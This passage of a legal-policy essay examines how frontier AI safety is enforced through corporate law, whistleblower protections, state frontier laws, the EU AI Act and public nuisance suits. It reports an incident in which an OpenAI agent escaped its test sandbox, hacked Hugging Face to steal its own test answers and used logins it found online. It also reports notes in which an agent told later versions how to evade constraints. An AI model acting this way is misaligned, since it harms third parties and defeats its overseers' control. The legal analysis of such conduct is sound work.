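Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board may pursue the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of shareholders (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" and suggests that some investors might pay less for the shares because of it.

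Delaware lets shareholders sue a board that fails to balance profit against such a purpose, but only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, and 2% of a company of that size would cost about $17 billion. If the shares were listed, the required stake would fall to $2 million, which a pension fund or a well-financed campaign group could afford. A plaintiff in a derivative suit must also have owned shares when the alleged wrong occurred, so a group could not normally buy its stake after a reckless release and then sue over it.

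Winning would be much harder than getting into court. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board that read the safety tests and then released the hypothetical model would probably pass. Directors also owe members of the public no duty merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. In principle, a court could stop a release if the board's decision failed this lenient test, which would directly reduce the danger. In practice, the law is probably more useful as a defense for directors whom investors accuse of spending too much on safety.

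Anthropic's public shareholders would have little influence outside court. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, under the structure in the company's filing, its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore could not remove a board for taking too many risks or force a cautious board to take more.

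Formal control may also fail under pressure. According to Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, only three companies have ever given guardians of their mission the power to override investors. One attempt failed and another "already melted down once". Murray and Andhov describe how OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss Altman in 2023. He returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and the employees, and the board was replaced.

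### Employees who report a danger

An engineer who knows that her employer has not run half of its biology tests on an AI model has no better claim than any other resident to stop the model's release. But if the company fires her for reporting this, she can sue under whistleblower law over her lost salary.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so she can win even if there was no danger, whereas a resident seeking an injunction would have to prove the danger. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal,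 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

That part of SB 53 does not cover a salesperson who overhears the engineer, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. SB 53 also does not protect the engineer if she goes straight to a newspaper.

EU law is broader on both points. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, so the directive would not protect someone who reported a dangerous model that met every legal requirement. SB 53 does cover some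 dangers that break no rule.

Connecticut's 2026 AI law includes whistleblower protections related to frontier models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The law firm adds that the act "vests exclusive enforcement authority" under the state's unfair trade practices law. If that applies to the whistleblower provisions and leaves enforcement to the state, a dismissed employee would have to sue under another law.

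Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the robotics company in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. He alleged that it had dismissed him after he warned that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure AI said it had dismissed him for poor performance. A court could compensate Gruendel without deciding how safe the robots are or ordering any changes to them.

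The same is true of the engineer. SB 53 lets a judge issue a temporary order against retaliation, which might save her job but would not delay the model. Her report could do more than her lawsuit, because it would reveal the skipped tests. The prospect of a successful suit makes it safer for her to tell the attorney general, who can then investigate while there is still time to finish the tests.

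## Enforcement by attorneys general and regulators

If a statute requires a developer to run safety tests, skipping them is a violation, and an attorney general can ask a court for a penalty without identifying anyone the model has hurt. Public enforcement therefore avoids the main obstacle that private plaintiffs face, but it requires a legislature to have passed a suitable law and an official to be willing to use it.

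### Suing without a victim

A police officer can fine a driver for speeding on an empty road because the offence is exceeding the limit. Safety statutes likewise penalise the violation itself, whether or not it harms anyone. In *Vermont Agency*, the case about suits for a share of the penalty, the Supreme Court recognised that breaking a government's laws injures its sovereignty. The federal government therefore has standing to enforce federal statutes in federal court. A state suing in its own courts does not need Article III standing.

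A government with no such law to enforce must show an injury to sue, like any other plaintiff. In April 2025 Hawaii announced that it would sue fossil fuel companies, and the United States asked a federal court to stop it, arguing that the case would harm US sovereignty, commerce and energy policy. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) dismissed the federal suit on 15 April 2026 for lack of standing, because the feared harm would occur only if Hawaii won and the companies then reacted in a way that damaged federal interests. Seven months earlier, the same court had called Tamlyn Hunt's fears about AI speculative.

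### Frontier safety laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first US state law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. It requires companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to publish a safety plan and follow it. These companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

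A risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only if it passes the threshold given earlier (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) and involves a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition determines what the developer has to plan for. The attorney general can act before any such harm occurs, because a company breaks the law as soon as it ignores its plan.

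New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That version, contained in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Large developers pay for the office and must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state.

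Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the annual audits start in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may stop them from taking notes or making copies. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report.

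The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. If a test raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Office can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model before anyone is hurt.

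| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Only the attorney general can collect the penalty; the law does not mention other suits by the public |
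| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Similar plan; report within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Attorney general, with the new office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The Act creates no right to sue |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Same | Similar plan; report within 72 hours; annual outside audit from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The Act creates no right to sue |
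| EU AI Act, rules on models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Act creates no right to sue; whether consumer associations can seek an injunction is unsettled |

The New York act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, both leave other legal rights intact. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence and cite the developer's failure to follow its safety plan as evidence of carelessness. But nobody can sue under either act for that failure alone.

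In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation, not only victims, complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. However, these authorities mainly supervise AI systems, such as a bank's credit-scoring software. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the public has no right to complain to it. The GDPR let OQ sue the data protection authority in the SCHUFA case, but the AI Act gives complainants no such remedy.

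If the invented model's developer published a plan that accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk and then followed it, the three states would have little to enforce, because none of their laws sets a maximum level of risk. The AI Office could still examine the model and decide that the risk was unacceptable.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which Sam Altman said was its first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its plan required. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers,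 sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company admitted that its plan's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

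Under SB 53, a company may change its plan, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. An honest and reasonable mistake is a defence to a charge of making a false statement, but not to a charge of failing to follow the plan. If a court read the plan as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's good faith might therefore reduce the penalty without excusing the breach. But a court might instead accept the company's own reading of its ambiguous words, which would reward vague drafting.

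No court has had to resolve the dispute. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The press does not appear to have reported any action over that release. SB 53 gives the Midas Project no way to find out whether the office rejected its complaint, is still working on it or never read it.

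### The break-in at Hugging Face

The states responded much more visibly to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A letter of 3 August from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states describes the incident, based on press and company reports. OpenAI was testing how well an agent could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agent exploited a software flaw to get out.

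The agent then spent several days breaking into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to its own test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The agent also used four logins it found online to enter four other services. According to the letter, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agent was responsible. Earlier warning signs included notes in which a previous agent apparently told future versions of itself how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints.

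Hugging Face is an identifiable claimant, since it can sue over the damage to its own systems. The states were more concerned about possible future harm. They asked OpenAI to stop all tests of this kind until it showed that it could run them safely. They also told it to keep its records and not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) highlights their demand for the notes the agent wrote to itself.

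OpenAI could legally ignore the 15 attorneys general's request to stop testing, because a letter is not a court order. Destroying the records would be riskier, since a court could punish the company for it in a later case. None of the attorneys general came from California, New York or Illinois, so they had to cite consumer protection and privacy laws instead of a state frontier safety law.

SB 53 may not have helped them. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its definition covers only death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the break-in. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce that deception. OpenAI designed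 its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply, but the state would have to prove both the deception and the greater risk.

This gap was partly deliberate. According to a California Legislature analysis, one change to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". New York and Illinois adopted the same categories. As with the EU's definition of a serious incident, a near miss might not have to be reported, even if everyone learned something important from it. California could still ask whether OpenAI had followed its own plan, which must cover the risks of using models internally.

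Several states opened investigations into OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general announced one on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that the state subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also subpoenaed the company, according to *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (Law360). In early November, Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported an investigation by Delaware, whose attorney general had let OpenAI restructure a year earlier in return for safety commitments.

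An attorney general who suspects wrongdoing can use an investigative subpoena to order a company to hand over documents before anyone has filed a lawsuit, then use them to find out whether there is a case. Private plaintiffs usually can't see a company's internal records until a judge has declined to dismiss their case, and the court dismissed Hunt's first complaint before that stage.

The first known result was California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the Associated Press reported on 16 November in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The press does not appear to have reported a ruling or the outcome of the Alabama and Delaware investigations.

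### Public nuisance suits by states

California's complaint and the one Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026 both include a public nuisance claim. States could bring such claims long before there were laws about frontier models. Because a state represents the whole public, it does not have to prove the special injury that a private plaintiff usually must. If the state proves the nuisance, the court can order the defendant to end it or pay for its removal.

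Two Supreme Court cases show how much a state's suit depends on its evidence. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia sued smelters just across its border whose fumes were destroying its forests and crops. The Court held that the state could have an injunction because it had an interest in its land and air apart from the rights of individual owners. In *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), Missouri claimed that Chicago's sewage was carrying typhoid down the rivers to St Louis. The Court required clear proof of a serious danger, and Missouri lost because scientists disagreed about whether the bacteria could survive the journey. A state suing over an engineered pandemic that had not happened would have much less evidence than Missouri did.

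More recently, courts have disagreed about whether nuisance law covers dangerous products. A California court held former makers of lead paint liable. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It held that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product, partly because the company had no control over the pills after selling them.

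That reasoning fits AI models less well. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time, whereas a drug company loses much of that control once its drug reaches the pharmacy. The argument would be much stronger for a developer that had published its model's weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fall between these two cases, because OpenAI owned and operated them but did not know what they were doing.

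### Why an enforcer might not act

The law usually lets public officials decide not to enforce it, so an attorney general can ignore a serious warning. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review such decisions. Officials have to choose which cases to spend money on, and judges are poorly placed to make that choice for them.

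Officials may also wait for a victim even when the law does not require one. An elected official gets little credit for preventing a disaster nobody expected. The Midas Project's complaint concerned a missing precaution and drew no visible response, while the Hugging Face break-in made headlines and led to a joint letter, at least three subpoenas and a lawsuit. However, the break-in was more serious, and two cases cannot establish a pattern.

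Most attorneys general also lack the staff to judge whether a frontier model is safe. New York City's hiring law shows the difficulty on a smaller scale, since the enforcing department missed most of the possible violations that the comptroller's staff found. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their frontier laws, but SB 53 does not. Illinois's auditors will supply some expertise, but they will check whether a developer did what the law and its own plan required, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again.

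Penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer's plan promises the $200 million safety filter from the discussion of damages, and the developer leaves it out. In California, a single violation would cost at most $1 million. In New York, the state would have to prove 68 violations before the penalties exceeded the price of the filter:

$1 million + 67 × $3 million = $202 million.

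Unlike the invented citizen-suit clause, none of the three state laws makes each day a separate violation. The EU's limit is much higher. A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, so the filter would be cheaper if the company expected to be caught.

Political bargaining helped keep the American penalties low. New York's legislature originally set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At those levels, eight violations would have cost more than the filter. New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Hochul had pressed for large reductions and called the remaining stakes "modest". California's legislature also cut its penalty, from $10 million to $1 million.

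A penalty can still hurt a company by more than the amount it pays, because customers, investors and insurers will hear about it. Attorneys general can also combine these laws with older ones. For example, California's attorney general can ask for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas SB 53 mentions injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. Political pressure does not always favour the companies, either. All 15 attorneys general who signed the August letter are Republicans, and those of California and Delaware are Democrats, so both parties are involved.

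### Federal preemption and free speech

A federal law can override, or preempt, a state law that conflicts with it. The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, possible arguments against a state law in court include that it interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulation, or violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

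The federal government's defeat in Hawaii would not necessarily protect these laws. The federal district court there pointed out that the United States had not challenged any statute passed by Hawaii and was only predicting what the state would argue in a lawsuit. SB 53 already exists and imposes known duties, so a federal challenge to it would involve less guesswork, although the government would still have to show that the law injured it. The court's reasoning would be more useful to an attorney general whom the Justice Department tried to stop from suing an AI company under ordinary state law.

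The commerce argument looks weak after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farms affected were in other states. The argument that state laws conflict with federal regulation is also weak as long as Congress has not regulated frontier safety, but that could change quickly. The three states have prepared for this by each letting developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules, though Illinois would accept only rules that also required comparable audits.

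A federal law could remove state remedies without replacing them. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states sued power companies over their greenhouse gas emissions, claiming a public nuisance under federal common law. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to regulate those emissions, even though the agency had not yet done so. The Court left open whether the states could sue under state nuisance law, but Congress could bar those suits too. If Congress gave an AI regulator exclusive authority and the regulator did nothing, the states might have no remedy left.

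The free speech argument is more serious for these laws than for most safety rules, because they mainly make companies publish things. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The same court ruled that year in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that another California law probably violated the First Amendment. That law required online services to report on whether their products might expose children to harmful material, which the judges thought made companies give opinions on a controversial subject.

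A developer could say the same about a summary of its catastrophic risks. California could reply that states often make companies disclose facts about their own products, such as the side effects of a drug, and that SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods and words. That reply is more convincing for factual disclosures, such as whether testers got a model to produce usable instructions for a pathogen, than for the probability that the model will cause a disaster, which is much closer to an opinion.

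If a court struck down the publication duties, a state could still require developers to carry out tests and apply safeguards, because those rules govern conduct. But SB 53 specifies few of the tests or safeguards a developer needs. Most of those details are in the developer's published plan, so the state would have to write more specific rules of its own.

### Testing models and stopping training

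Some proposals from 2026 would go beyond enforcing companies' promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for US legislation to require outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

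Outside testers would deliberately search for dangerous answers, which explanation rights cannot do. Evaluators inside a company might also notice an escaped agent sooner than an attorney general who relies on news reports. A regulator that can stop a training run does not have to rely on a $1 million penalty to change a company's decision.

But these powers would not make a passive regulator act. If training continues unless a regulator blocks it, a regulator who does nothing has in effect approved it. Under a permit system, inaction blocks training instead, because the developer has to wait for approval, as a drug company does before selling a new medicine. This is safer when officials are slow or timid, but it delays harmless models and gives established companies more reason to influence the regulator. Sacks's objection has some force here, since the largest developers can best afford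 the tests and may help to design them.

Any regulator would also have to decide how much risk to allow. The US nuclear regulator has long used 1 in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core, the same probability as the hypothetical disaster. But core damage does not necessarily kill anyone, and engineers can estimate its likelihood from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. No comparable data exist for a frontier model. An AI regulator might do better to require particular safeguards and refuse permission when a developer could not show that they worked.

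### Private pressure on a passive enforcer

Private parties have few ways to force an attorney general to enforce a frontier safety law. *Heckler* is a federal case, but state courts also give prosecutors wide discretion. All three state laws set up a system for the public to report incidents, but officials must review only developers' reports and need not review the public's. None of the three laws gives the public a right to challenge inaction like the one that helped Massachusetts against the EPA, though a citizen-suit clause would provide one.

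Private lawsuits can still make it harder for an attorney general not to act. The safety committee's requests to delay releases became public through testimony in Elon Musk's suit, and an attorney general can use such evidence without paying to find it. Illinois's published audits may provide more from 2028. The four nonprofits that want to halt frontier development sued just before California did. Bonta's office was already investigating, so their suit may not have prompted California's, but the office would have found it awkward to do nothing while private groups litigated the same break-in.

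A private group with a weak case may lead a court to rule that nuisance law does not cover AI development at all, and the attorney general would then have to deal with that precedent. A state can reduce this risk by asking to be heard in the private case or by bringing a narrower case of its own first.

In California, a private plaintiff might be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalty, but the law does not forbid other suits and leaves existing remedies in place. A plaintiff who had lost money could try to sue over a violation of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law, as the plaintiff in *Lucky Stores* did over violations of the ban on selling cigarettes to minors. After *Kwikset*, the price paid for a mislabelled product might be enough of a loss.

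Suppose a programmer paid $20 for a month of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had said it followed its safety plan, and a court later agreed with the Midas Project that it had not. She could argue that she would not have paid had she known, and ask for an order requiring the missing safeguards, which would protect people who had never used the model. OpenAI would answer that the legislature meant to leave all enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general. California's courts have not yet decided the question.
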